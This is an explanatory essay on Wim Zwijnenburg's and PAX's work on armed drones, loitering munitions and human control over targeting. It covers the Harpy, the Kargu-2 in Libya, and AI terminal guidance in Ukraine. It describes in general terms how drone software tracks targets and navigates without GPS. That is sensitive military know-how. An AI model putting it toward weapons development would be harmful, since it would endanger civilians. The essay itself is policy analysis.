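# Wim Zwijnenburg on autonomy in weapons systems and loitering munitions

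## Who is Wim Zwijnenburg, and what is the debate about?

Wim Zwijnenburg is a researcher and campaigner at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation called IKV Pax Christi until 2014. He works on humanitarian disarmament, the effort to restrict weapons because of the harm they do to civilians, and has written about military drones since 2011. A drone is an aircraft without a crew on board, whether a person flies it remotely or software does. In older texts, it is called an unmanned aerial vehicle, or UAV.

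Armed forces first used drones mainly for surveillance. In October 2001 the United States began firing missiles from them. *Unmanned Ambitions* (Zwijnenburg and Postma 2018) reports that by 2018, 24 states had armed drones and more than 90 had military drones of some kind. Over the same years, software took over more of the tasks on board, from holding a course to following a moving object. The debate is about whether a machine may choose what to attack and, if a person has to stay in charge, what that person must do. States have discussed these questions in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Zwijnenburg came to them through his work on the drone trade and on the wars in which armies and militias use drones.

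### His work at PAX and elsewhere

In April 2026, Zwijnenburg was still the contact on PAX's *Armed drones* page, with the title Project Leader Humanitarian Disarmament. Roos Boer also had that title in October 2025, according to PAX (2025), which reported from the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where states discuss disarmament each autumn.

Zwijnenburg also coordinated the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of civil society groups that press governments on the legality and openness of drone strikes. Some biographies, including an undated one on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), still list this as a current post, but PAX coordinated the Forum only from 2015 to 2021.

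The same biography describes him as a long-time contributor to Bellingcat, a collective that reconstructs events from public material such as videos, photographs and satellite images. PAX studies drones in much the same way, and several of his reports consist largely of such evidence about which models turned up in which wars, who made them and what they carried. He has done field work in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine. The other half of his career concerns the damage war does to the environment and public health. PAX received a UN award for this work in 2017, which he accepted.

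### The drone publications

Zwijnenburg has written most of his longer work on drones with colleagues, and PAX has published it. Some of the reports are safer to attribute to PAX than to him.

- May 2011: Zwijnenburg and Oudes, in *Does unmanned make unacceptable?*, set out the ethical and legal questions that drones and military robots raise. Cor Oudes was a policy officer for security and disarmament at IKV Pax Christi, as Zwijnenburg was then.
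- August 2015: PAX's *Unmanned & Uncontrolled* (2015) dealt with export controls, which PAX found inadequate for military and civilian drones alike. This one is best read as PAX's position.
- July 2018: *Unmanned Ambitions*, with Foeke Postma, covered the states then entering the drone market. The two counted 21 of them, making over 60 types of small and medium-sized military drone.
- August 2020: Zwijnenburg and Jansen (2020), in *Violent Skies*, compared the wars in Yemen and eastern Ukraine and found at least 40 types of drone from 12 countries.
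- October 2023: PAX's *Between terror strikes and targeted killings* (2023) traced the use of drones in Iraq by every armed party there. Zwijnenburg presented it at the UN in New York.
- December 2023: Muñoz, Pol and Zwijnenburg (2023), in *Informal roundtable meeting on military drones in Africa*, wrote up a meeting in Geneva on three decades of drone use on the continent.

PAX has since published another paper, which it announced in *Why Drones Need to be Part of the UN Disarmament Debate*. In that text, PAX, again writing as an organisation, asks the General Assembly to take up the spread of drones of every size, from large military aircraft to converted hobby models.

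Zwijnenburg's shorter pieces cover the same subjects. Zwijnenburg (2014), in *PAX raises concerns about the impact of armed drones*, reproduced a statement to the First Committee that called for stricter norms, more openness and the inclusion of unmanned systems in arms control agreements. Zwijnenburg (2017), in *Why the EU should uphold human rights in its defence policy*, warned that governments under pressure to fight terrorism without losing soldiers would find armed drones "far too easy" an answer. When *Violent Skies* came out, PAX's *Deadly drones increasingly deployed in conflicts* quoted his complaint that states "seem to lack any sense of urgency".

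Zwijnenburg's main subject is the spread and use of armed drones: who builds them, who buys them, whom they kill and which laws apply. Autonomy is one part of that subject. *Unmanned Ambitions*, which he wrote with Postma, has a long chapter on producers such as India, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine, and another on export controls. It covers autonomy in a box of about a page, some lines on loitering munitions and an entry in its list of future technologies.

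PAX has a separate programme on autonomous weapons, with its own authors. Kayser (2022), for instance, reviewed ten existing weapons in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a paper for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that PAX helped found in 2013. But the two lines of work share a starting point. PAX's *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* (2023), a Dutch policy brief on why a treaty is necessary, dates the organisation's first writing on autonomous weapons to 2011, the year of the report by Zwijnenburg and Oudes. ICIP's *Killer robots*, an article from a Catalan peace institute, confirms that IKV Pax Christi's May 2011 drone report also covered fully autonomous weapons.

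The debates about armed drones and autonomous weapons have since become more separate. In October 2025 Boer read out PAX's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2025) at the UN on behalf of 19 organisations. It covered attacks on civilians, unlawful killings and the trade in parts, but did not mention autonomy. This may be because PAX explains the word "drone" to the public as a remotely controlled aircraft. Under that definition a drone always has a pilot, so one that picks its own targets is left for others to address.

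### One vehicle, three positions for the human

The files overlap because of the loitering munition, an expendable drone with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area, typically for hours, before diving into a target. Zwijnenburg and Postma write that "the drone is also the missile". They list its usual features as an internal warhead, in-flight controls, onboard sensors and little or no means of recovery.

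Loitering munitions go by several names. Newspapers call them "suicide drones", which Zwijnenburg and Postma consider improper, or "kamikaze drones", which Zwijnenburg and Alies Jansen used in 2020. "One-way attack drone" is a wider term because it also covers models that fly straight to coordinates set before launch, without loitering. Some experts would not call any of these weapons drones, since they cannot land and fly again. Zwijnenburg and Postma disagree, at least where export rules are concerned, because the weapons have the propulsion, guidance and materials of a drone and lack only the ability to land.

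Suppose such a munition is circling over a road, and its camera picks up a truck that its software classes as a military vehicle.

In the first version, the human is in the loop. The software marks the truck on a screen and waits for an operator, who looks at the picture, perhaps notices people climbing out of the back, and approves or refuses the strike. If the operator does nothing, or jamming cuts the radio link, the strike doesn't happen.

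With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The software has already selected the truck and begins its attack while the operator watches. An operator who hesitates, or who is busy with another screen, has in effect allowed the strike. The veto is also less useful the less time the operator has to use it.

With the human out of the loop, the operator's part ends after launching the munition with an area to search and a kind of target to look for. The munition finds the truck, matches it to that kind of target and dives. Nobody judges whether to attack this truck at that moment, and the operator may learn what the munition hit only afterwards, if at all. This is what campaigners call an autonomous weapon system, or "killer robot", meaning a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it.

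Real systems mix these positions. A reporter for the American news site WhoWhatWhy watched a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, test a small attack drone on an old Lada near Kyiv. The operator locked on to the car, and the drone then adjusted its own path and dived. Just before impact, the operator took back control and broke off the attack. The human was in the loop for the choice of target, but could only intervene during the dive. Whether this drone is autonomous depends on which task is meant. The debate is about autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, and hardly anyone objects to autonomous navigation, such as a drone steering itself home after losing its signal.

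Having a human in the loop does not settle the matter either. If the first operator had to review forty marked vehicles an hour, with only a few seconds for each, every strike would have an approval, but the approvals would mean very little. The demand for meaningful human control is therefore that a person understand, direct and answer for each attack, not merely switch the weapon on. PAX's *Killer Robots*, the web page of its autonomous weapons programme, makes this the dividing line for what the law should allow.

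In 2018, Zwijnenburg and Postma wrote that most people would agree that weapons able to kill or cause suffering should always be under some adequate form of human control, but they doubted this agreement would last as software for identifying targets improved. They left open whether a person can "meaningfully intervene" in a system that processes information far faster than any human. Their example was missile defence, where reaction speed decides the outcome and machines already outperform people under some conditions.

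### Two meanings of "full autonomy"

The same passage, a box titled "Autonomy and Automation in drones", contains the definitions that Zwijnenburg's later readers are most likely to misunderstand. He and Postma first define an automated drone as one in which a human operator decides on the course of action and supervises it throughout, so the human is always in the loop. Many engineers would instead call a device automatic because it runs unattended, as a thermostat or a landmine does.

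They called autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses its own actions, "notoriously difficult to define", and treated it as a scale. Towards the lower end, a machine follows adaptable rules, usually in a controlled environment, with a human on the loop. Further up are unsupervised systems, whose operators no longer control the decisions. The top of the scale is "full autonomy", where the drone decides and acts independently of human decision-making. They said this would require a very sophisticated artificial intelligence able to operate in a complex, open environment, and that no such system was yet in operation. They thought most drones of 2018 were best described as automated, though these could decide minor matters for themselves. They cited Taranis, a British experimental aircraft whose makers wanted it to fly for long periods without human control, as a sign of what was coming.

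The condition about complex, open surroundings makes "full autonomy" much narrower than the campaigners' "selects and attacks targets without further human action". Under the narrower definition, a machine has to cope with a crowded, changing place roughly as a competent soldier would. The campaigners' definition depends only on what the human still does, so a crude weapon can meet it. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for enemy radars and attacks them by homing in on their signals, which requires no general grasp of its surroundings. Zwijnenburg and Postma mention its self-navigating targeting system two pages after the statement that fully autonomous drones do not exist, which is consistent with their definition.

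PAX's *Slippery Slope*, a study of the arms industry, uses the campaigners' broad meaning. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems able to select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control, and sets no minimum level of intelligence for them. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the narrow meaning. It follows the US military in tying autonomy to "complex and unpredictable environments", and on that basis finds no autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* likewise describes full autonomy as "well out of reach".

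PAX points to the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone that, according to a UN report, was used in Libya with programming that let it attack without a data link to its operator. People who agree on what each weapon can do may still disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use or remain a distant prospect, because they define autonomy differently. The definition matters a good deal for policy, because a ban on full autonomy in the narrow sense would forbid something that nobody had in 2018 and would not cover the Harpy.

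## Why does he expect the spread of drones to lead to autonomous targeting?

Zwijnenburg has never laid out this argument in one place. Its parts are spread over three reports that he wrote with three different colleagues between 2011 and 2020. Roughly, the argument is that as drones get cheaper, more armies and militias buy them, and their opponents learn to cut the radio link between drone and pilot. Buyers then prefer drones that can complete a mission without a pilot. The reports contain most of this argument but little of its last step, in which the drone also selects the target.

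### The reasons given in 2011

Zwijnenburg and Oudes discussed autonomy in about a page, starting with the autopilot of a passenger plane, which takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people. They saw several reasons why armed forces would want more autonomy. A robot that does more by itself saves money because it needs fewer people, who only have to monitor it. Robots also react faster than humans and can process more data at once. A robot that acts on its own can also carry on when something disrupts the signal from its operator. Their clearest example was under water, where radio barely travels, so most unmanned vessels trailed a control cable.

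The point about speed applies most directly to weapons. In 2011 a drone could mark a target with a laser, but a person decided whether to fire. Zwijnenburg and Oudes wrote that because a robot responds faster, "it seems logical to have the robot do this". They pointed to machines that could already find, follow and knock out a source of enemy fire within milliseconds. They were describing how a military planner would reason, and they raised their own moral objections later in the report.

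They thought complete autonomy was "still far away" and that machines would handle standard procedures for the time being. A human would "probably always be needed" as the last link, above all for hostile actions. But they also noted that research on robots able to choose and attack targets was gathering pace because armed forces wanted it, and they cited the US Air Force's assumption that autonomous armed aircraft would be operational by 2047. That date deserves little weight because it comes from a 2009 planning document covering the years up to 2047, so it may only mean that the aircraft were expected at some point in that period.

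None of these reasons depends on how many countries own drones. Even if only one country had them, its air force would want to save on pilots. When Zwijnenburg and Oudes wrote, 40 countries had drones by a UN expert's count. Only the United States, Britain and Israel were known to use armed ones, and Hezbollah was the only armed group known to have flown a drone.

### The "AK-47" of drones

Seven years later, more than 90 states had military drones. Zwijnenburg and Postma were more interested in 21 newer producers than in the market leaders (the United States, Israel and China). Most of the newer producers' drones could fly without a complex satellite system, which makes such drones suitable for poorly funded armies and for armed groups. They wrote that the pressing question was who would develop the "AK-47 version of the drone", meaning one that is cheap, easy to make and fly, and within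 reach of both states and armed groups.

In the next sentence they list autonomy with swarming, cheaper materials, longer endurance and miniaturisation as developments that could change warfare in combination with such a drone. They don't claim there that either autonomy or the spread of drones causes the other. They do connect the two in the conclusion, but they say that greater autonomy will make drones more attractive, not that the spread of drones will lead to autonomy.

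Still, a causal link can be pieced together from passages in the report about other things. Zwijnenburg and Postma note that training and supporting a person usually costs more than buying and maintaining a drone. That gap widens as drones get cheaper, and an army that can afford a thousand drones but not a thousand pilots will want each pilot to fly several. Zwijnenburg and Postma also expect military users to adopt software from the civilian market, such as that of an American camera drone that follows its owner by itself, and they list free autopilot programs that anyone can download. If cheap drones come with tracking software, selling them also spreads some autonomy.

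Cost and software both matter in swarms, which are groups of drones that stay in contact, avoid collisions and divide up a task, so that one operator can handle many as easily as one. Zwijnenburg and Postma imagine a swarm attacking vehicles. The software calculates that an armoured vehicle needs more drones than a soft-skinned one, assigns them, and sends surplus drones home or makes them self-destruct. This would be autonomous targeting in a fairly strong sense, because an operator who had to approve every choice would again be doing the work of many pilots.

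The real examples in Zwijnenburg and Postma's report were more modest. In October 2016, three American F/A-18 jets released 103 Perdix micro-drones. China flew 119 micro-drones in June 2017, and that December about two dozen small Chinese aircraft rehearsed a reconnaissance mission, partly on their own. These were all tests. The only hostile "swarm" in the report was a January 2018 attack on Russian bases, in which a Syrian armed group used 13 home-made, GPS-guided drones built largely of plywood. Kunertova (2023), in *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones depends on...*, calls attacks like this, in which many drones arrive together without coordinating, "fake swarms". Zwijnenburg and Postma also warn that a fair number of the advanced autonomous systems shown at arms fairs may never enter service.

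### Jamming over the Donbas

In *Violent Skies*, Zwijnenburg and Jansen considered an opponent who fights back, which the 2018 report does not do. They collected news reports, social media posts and images of drones in Yemen since 2002 and in eastern Ukraine since 2014, identified the models, and listed them by user and country of origin. They found 22 types in Yemen and 23 in Ukraine, but the combined total is given as at least 40 because some flew in both wars.

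The two acknowledge that open sources show only part of what happens on the ground, and that the incident counts they took from media monitoring were unverified. Their method is good for showing that a particular model was present in a particular war, but much weaker for showing autonomy, because a photograph of a wreck seldom shows who or what chose the target.

Ukraine's experience shows why a military would want a drone that can fly itself without transmitting, since an enemy can cut a radio link or use it to find the pilot. The United States had given Ukraine $12 million worth of Ravens, small reconnaissance drones whose older versions used analogue control. They were so easy to jam, and their video so easy to intercept, that the army took them out of service in 2016. Russian electronic warfare units also traced the signals of Ukrainian drones back to their operators, some of whom died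 in the strikes that followed. Commercial drones with weak encryption fared worse, because an enemy could take over the controls.

Zwijnenburg and Jansen do not conclude that the spread of drones will lead to autonomous targeting. They mention artificial intelligence only in passing, and they write that after the Ravens failed, the Ukrainian army went looking for "less vulnerable systems", which could just mean better radios. Their Yemeni material points away from autonomy. The Houthis, the armed movement that took the capital in 2014, had drones with a range of up to 1,500 kilometres and aimed them at airports and oil refineries. Because these targets don't move, a drone needs their coordinates and does not have to recognise anything.

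### Where the reader has to fill in

Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. Drones become cheap, and many states and armed groups acquire them. Zwijnenburg and Postma document this.
2. Their enemies learn to jam them. Zwijnenburg and Jansen document this too.
3. Jamming makes a drone that can act without its operator more valuable. Zwijnenburg and Oudes stated the principle in 2011, before there was much jamming to observe.
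4. Armed forces choose autonomy over the other remedies for jamming. None of the three reports argues this.
5. The autonomy extends to selecting targets. The reports treat this as a danger on the horizon, and the 2011 one expected a human to remain the last link.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has examined the gap between wanting autonomous weapons and adopting them. Its paper *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* accepts that armed groups could already build a crude autonomous weapon from commercial parts. But it argues that such weapons spread only if they offer an advantage over the alternatives, and that advanced conventional weapons still had the advantage in many areas. The war in Ukraine offers a way to check whether jamming has changed that.

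### Machine vision in Ukraine

In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites this figure and reports that, to address the problem, Ukrainian forces were starting to use software from the company NORDA Dynamics that steers a drone using images from its camera.

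A pilot uses live video to fly a small explosive first-person-view (FPV) drone, finds a target and locks on to it. Software then tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep the target centred in the picture. The camera and computer are both on board, so the dive continues if jamming cuts the radio link. According to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026), the software typically takes over for the final several hundred metres.

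Drones with a longer range must also find their way to the target. Ukrainian officials explain the method in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The drone's cameras scan roads, rivers and terrain, and its software compares them with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position without GPS. Near the target, the drone switches from manual to autonomous control and searches the live video for military equipment.

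AI drones were still not very common in June 2025, as the title of the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* indicates. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes the institute's finding that neither side was fielding them at scale. That had changed a year later. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, describes a Slovak volunteer, Jakub Jajcay, who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disillusioned because jamming threw so many drones off course. In the months after he left, AI guidance spread through the short-range FPV fleet. In 2026 it reached fixed-wing drones, which from that spring were striking supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. By October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian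 units flew the autonomous drone of a single company, The Fourth Law, and that Russia was also using AI drones.

Adoption is uneven, though. Shooting down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, looks like an ideal job for a fast machine, but Ukrainian interceptors made only dozens of AI-assisted hits on them between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times article reposted by JL (2026).

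The most often repeated performance figure, from a think-tank study covered by Breaking Defense (2025), is that AI raises the odds of a hit "three- or four-fold". It cannot be a multiple of the Reuters figure, because four times even 30 per cent is more than 100. The study must have started from a much lower hit rate, perhaps that of drones under heavy jamming. An improvement is believable, but the exact factor is unreliable. The drones' limits also change quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, which looked ahead to 2027, noted that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. If Axe is right about the convoys, they probably could by the spring of 2026.

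### What the human still decides

In most of these systems a person picks the target and the machine does the flying. Operators of the Russian Tyuvik, a light attack drone, choose the target before the drone strikes by itself, according to developers cited by the Institute for the Study of War. Software does more in some Ukrainian drones, where it finds possible targets and the operator confirms which are real, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026). CSIS found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. As of September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN still judged that AI could not fully replace the operator, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026).

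So jamming has led to autonomy in the last stretch of the attack, while people still mostly choose the target. But the software is designed to carry on without a signal, which also takes away the pilot's last chance to notice a mistake. If jamming had cut the signal in The Fourth Law's test, the operator could not have broken off the dive on the old Lada.

Russia may have gone further. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U strike drone near Pokrovsk. Frontliner writes that the V2U identifies and selects targets independently, and it describes the Geran-4, unveiled in 2026, in similar terms. If this is accurate, the fifth step has already happened. But Frontliner is a Ukrainian outlet describing enemy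 weapons, and a drone that can select targets did not necessarily do so in any particular attack.

The Ukrainian strike on Russian aircraft is a borderline case. People had decided to attack those aircraft, but Ukraine says the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal. The software may therefore have determined which aircraft a drone hit once it lost signal.

### Cheap drones that still have pilots

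Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones carry out over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Human pilots could be behind nearly all of those strikes, so high figures for drone use in general are not evidence of autonomy.

The claim that drones have transformed the war used to be easier to dispute. In early 2023, Kunertova thought their effect was "evolutionary, not revolutionary", because small drones mostly helped artillery fire faster and more accurately, as drones had already done in the 1960s, and soldiers were still dying mainly in firefights. The point about firefights is now out of date, since the Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank, attributes around three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties to drones. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, also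 credits air and ground robots, autonomy and swarming with helping Ukraine retake territory that year. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst takes a more moderate sceptical view, granting that drones have helped but attributing much more of Ukraine's improvement to using them together with infantry and artillery.

The more serious difficulty for the argument is that armies can counter jamming with a cable instead of autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass fibre as it flies, and video and commands travel along it, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. Zwijnenburg and Oudes had noted the same solution under water. The pilot keeps control until impact, so in this case jamming has led to a more dependable human veto. But the drone can fly only as far as its reel allows, and each drone still needs its own pilot, so the cable does nothing for the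 shortage of operators. If that shortage eventually drives armies to full autonomy, the old argument about money will have mattered more than jamming.

Outside Ukraine, cheap drones have spread widely without choosing their own targets. The Egmont Institute counts 484 drone strikes in 13 African countries in 2024. In February 2025 the jihadist group JNIM attacked army positions in Burkina Faso with FPV drones that dropped explosives made from plastic bottles. Ukrainian specialists are training rebels in northern Mali on fibre-optic models. The closest thing to autonomy in the institute's account is a UN report that the Islamic State's West African branch uses offline AI tools to help its drones avoid detection and jamming. These tools help the drones reach a target but don't choose it. Many of the people facing these drones have no means of jamming them, and without jamming, the strongest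 reason in Zwijnenburg's reports for taking the pilot out of the attack doesn't apply.

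## What do loitering munitions show about human control?

Zwijnenburg first made the case for human control in 2011, in a few pages on autonomous drones written with Oudes. Their two main objections were that there might be nobody to hold responsible for deaths the drones caused, and that questions arise in war that they thought a computer could not settle.

### Who answers, and who judges

Zwijnenburg and Oudes asked whether the manufacturer or the programmers would be responsible if an armed drone killed civilians with no human in the loop, or whether responsibility would get "stuck somewhere in the middle". They thought this mattered because the law of war largely depends on being able to hold someone responsible for violence.

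The commander who sent the drone could be held responsible, just as a commander answers for an artillery barrage. But Zwijnenburg and Oudes had doubts about responsibility even where a person pulls the trigger. They cited two Dutch researchers, Royakkers and Van Est, who thought it unreasonable to blame drone operators for a decision to fire, because automated systems give them an abstract picture they cannot check.

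Zwijnenburg and Oudes used examples to support the objection about judgement. They believed that only a human could properly consider civilians' dignity when deciding whether an army may attack an anti-aircraft gun on a school roof or an enemy unit that has taken cover in a busy market. They also quoted a manufacturer of autonomous army vehicles, who wanted the vehicle to stop for a child but run over a man with a grenade launcher. They asked what it should do about a child with a grenade launcher, or a wounded enemy soldier. A person might calm the child and get the weapon away from him. They concluded that autonomous weapons "seem unsuitable for use in war zones".

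Some of the supporting arguments have aged badly. Computers can work with probabilities, so Zwijnenburg and Oudes were wrong to reason that systems programmed in a binary language cannot handle questions without a yes-or-no answer. They also borrowed an example of a computer that couldn't tell an apple from a tomato, which is no longer a difficult task. The gun on the school roof is a better example because recognising it is easier than deciding whether to attack. That decision depends on whether children are in the building, how much damage the gun is doing and whether there is another way to stop it. If software could one day weigh all this as well as an officer does, the argument from judgement would fail, and the case for human control would depend on responsibility.

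### The Goalkeeper and the airliner

Zwijnenburg and Oudes concluded that humans must interpret the situation and make the decisions in war, and that "this may never be left to computers or computer-generated data". Yet a few pages earlier they accepted a weapon that leaves the decision to a computer. The Goalkeeper, a ship-mounted gun made by Thales, shoots down incoming projectiles by itself because people are too slow and inaccurate to do it. The United States and Britain had adapted a similar system to protect bases in Iraq. Zwijnenburg and Oudes thought the Goalkeeper's automation clearly made soldiers safer.

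They placed such weapons in a "grey area" and gave two examples of what can go wrong with them. In 2007, South African soldiers were testing a weapon of this type when an error in it killed nine people and wounded 14. In 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. Nobody has conclusively explained why, but some people blame software that led the officers to mistake the plane for a fighter.

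The airliner is the more difficult case for anyone who wants a human in the loop, because officers decided to fire. If the software was at fault, it misled them before they decided, and a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the passengers.

Zwijnenburg and Oudes called it essential to think about the limits of automation, but they didn't specify those limits. What the weapon shoots at and where is a more promising test than soldiers' safety. A missile in flight has nobody on board, and there are usually few bystanders around a warship. Soldiers' safety can't be the test because it would justify a great many armed robots, and Zwijnenburg and Oudes themselves wanted to balance it against the safety of civilians.

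The ICRC similarly said in August 2021 that armed forces were mostly using autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the law of war, reproduces the statement. The Goalkeeper fits that description fairly well, but a loitering munition may not, because it can spend hours over land searching for a target.

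### The Harpy has no camera

In 2018, Zwijnenburg and Postma described loitering munitions as filling the gap between guided missiles and drones. Many are small enough for infantry to carry, and they let soldiers on the ground hit targets more precisely than other munitions do. Zwijnenburg and Postma conceded that this "smart targeting" may reduce harm to bystanders but warned, using the Harpy as an example, that human supervision of lethal action becomes a pressing question as the industry moves towards greater autonomy.

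*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) explains how the Harpy works. The operator chooses an area, and the Harpy flies there along a programmed route or by GPS. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours, listening for radar signals in preset frequency bands. When it detects a match, it homes in on the signal and dives. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. People have decided to destroy enemy radars in that area, but the Harpy selects which radar to attack.

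Zwijnenburg and Postma define full autonomy narrowly enough to deny that it existed in 2018, even though the Harpy did. But their description of current systems as automated, with the human still in the loop, needed an exception, because a Harpy can dive with nobody in the loop. On their own scale, it belongs with the unsupervised systems. A reader who relied only on their definitions could easily conclude that machines choosing their own targets did not yet exist, although Israel had developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s and its maker had sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

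The campaigners' broader definition also has a drawback. Rešlová includes an article from The Verge pointing out that if any machine that targets combatants without human oversight is a killer robot, so is a landmine. The article also quotes Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, who says the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has shifted over the decades.

The Harpy is a good test of the argument about the school roof. A radar signal identifies a military target about as reliably as anything can. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in their backpack. But the Harpy has no camera, so it cannot distinguish a radar in the desert from a radar on top of a school. Its operators can deal with this only in advance, by choosing an area with no schools in it. That is feasible for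 a small area and a short flight. Over nine hours, a mobile radar and civilians may end up next to each other, and nobody looks again before the Harpy strikes.

### What manufacturers advertise

Bode and Watts examined how far loitering munitions in general had gone in this direction. They catalogued 24 models from companies in ten countries, using brochures, official statements, news reports and social media. They also studied how armed forces had used such weapons in Libya, Ukraine and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They left out Iranian models such as the Shahed 136 and armed groups' use of loitering munitions, so they covered little of the cheap end of the market that interests Zwijnenburg.

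According to the catalogue and a blog post that Bode and Watts published in June 2023:

- All 24 appeared to have some ability to navigate by themselves.
- At least eight appeared to have software for recognising targets or objects.
- Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead for attacks on people.
- Manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

The last two figures show a large change from the Harpy. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have concentrated on smaller munitions for infantry and special forces to use against targets that include soldiers and light vehicles. The anti-personnel models can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, with ranges of five to 50 kilometres. A person doesn't emit a distinctive signal as a radar does, so software has to identify people by their appearance, which is far less reliable.

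Most manufacturers said that a human had to approve each attack, and most of the munitions let the operator abort. By that account, they were not autonomous weapons. But Bode and Watts worried that some seemed to have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without approval. The head of AeroVironment, the American company behind the Switchblade munitions, had said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If so, the requirement for approval is a matter of policy and software settings, and an army under pressure could drop it.

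The catalogue is better evidence of what companies sell than of what soldiers do. Bode and Watts acknowledge that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down before the UN, and that public sources cannot show which functions crews use. Their broader conclusion, that automation already appears to have reduced the quality of human control, is therefore an inference from design and a few wars. They also had some ties to the campaign for a treaty. They published the study with Article 36, a British group that wants such weapons regulated, and PAX's Daan Kayser commented on drafts.

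They recommend legally binding rules that would require a person to continue assessing each target directly and in real time. States would limit how long and over how large an area such weapons could operate, keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas, and ban autonomous attacks on people. States would also keep machine learning out of targeting and publish more about operators' training and how they control these weapons.

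These recommendations are not fully consistent. Requiring a person to assess every target would already rule out autonomous loitering munitions, so a separate rule keeping them out of towns would be redundant. Taken literally, the same requirement would also seem to rule out the Goalkeeper, which exists because people react too slowly. The limits on area, time and type of target are easier to reconcile with the exception that Zwijnenburg and Oudes made in 2011.

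### What happened in Libya

The best-known case of a loitering munition supposedly attacking people by itself comes from a few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo. The Panel described an offensive that the Libyan government began in March 2020 against forces affiliated with the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

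The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter that can fly for about half an hour. The Panel found that Turkey had supplied it to the government's side in violation of the embargo. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone without an operator's approval. Because the Panel wrote "or", ordinary armed drones may have made the attacks. A weapon may also have a data link even if it can work without one.

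The Panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. The Verge took the Panel's mention of "significant casualties" to mean losses among Haftar's forces in general, but the phrase most naturally refers to their Pantsir air defence systems. The government's side was also firing howitzers and rocket launchers in the same offensive, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to a Kargu-2.

The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Before the UN document came out, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning algorithms. Afterwards, it emphasised the human in the loop and described autonomy as limited to navigation. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its language but not the technology. That undermines the denial about what the weapon can do, but it doesn't prove that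 anyone used those abilities in Libya. Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" autonomous use, while McDonald was more sceptical.

Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control, so better photographs probably wouldn't show which mode it was in. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires human approval, because an inspector or a researcher such as Zwijnenburg can identify the model from its wreckage and still not know whether anybody approved the attack.

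The Panel also listed a Harpy, identified in April 2020, among the embargo violations, but named no supplier. News coverage concentrated on the Kargu-2, even though the Harpy's ability to select its own target is much better established.

### Could these weapons spare civilians?

The strongest argument for loitering munitions is that they give soldiers time to look and a chance to change their minds, whereas nobody can call back a mortar shell. The Harop, a later Israeli munition from the maker of the Harpy, has a camera and a two-way data link. Its operator picks the area, can redirect the munition in flight, inspects the target on video before attacking and can still abort if, say, a civilian walks into view. After aborting, the same Harop can attack again. For a target in a town, this could well be safer than artillery.

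But an abort button is useful only if somebody is watching, so the Harop's advantages are an argument for keeping the operator in control.

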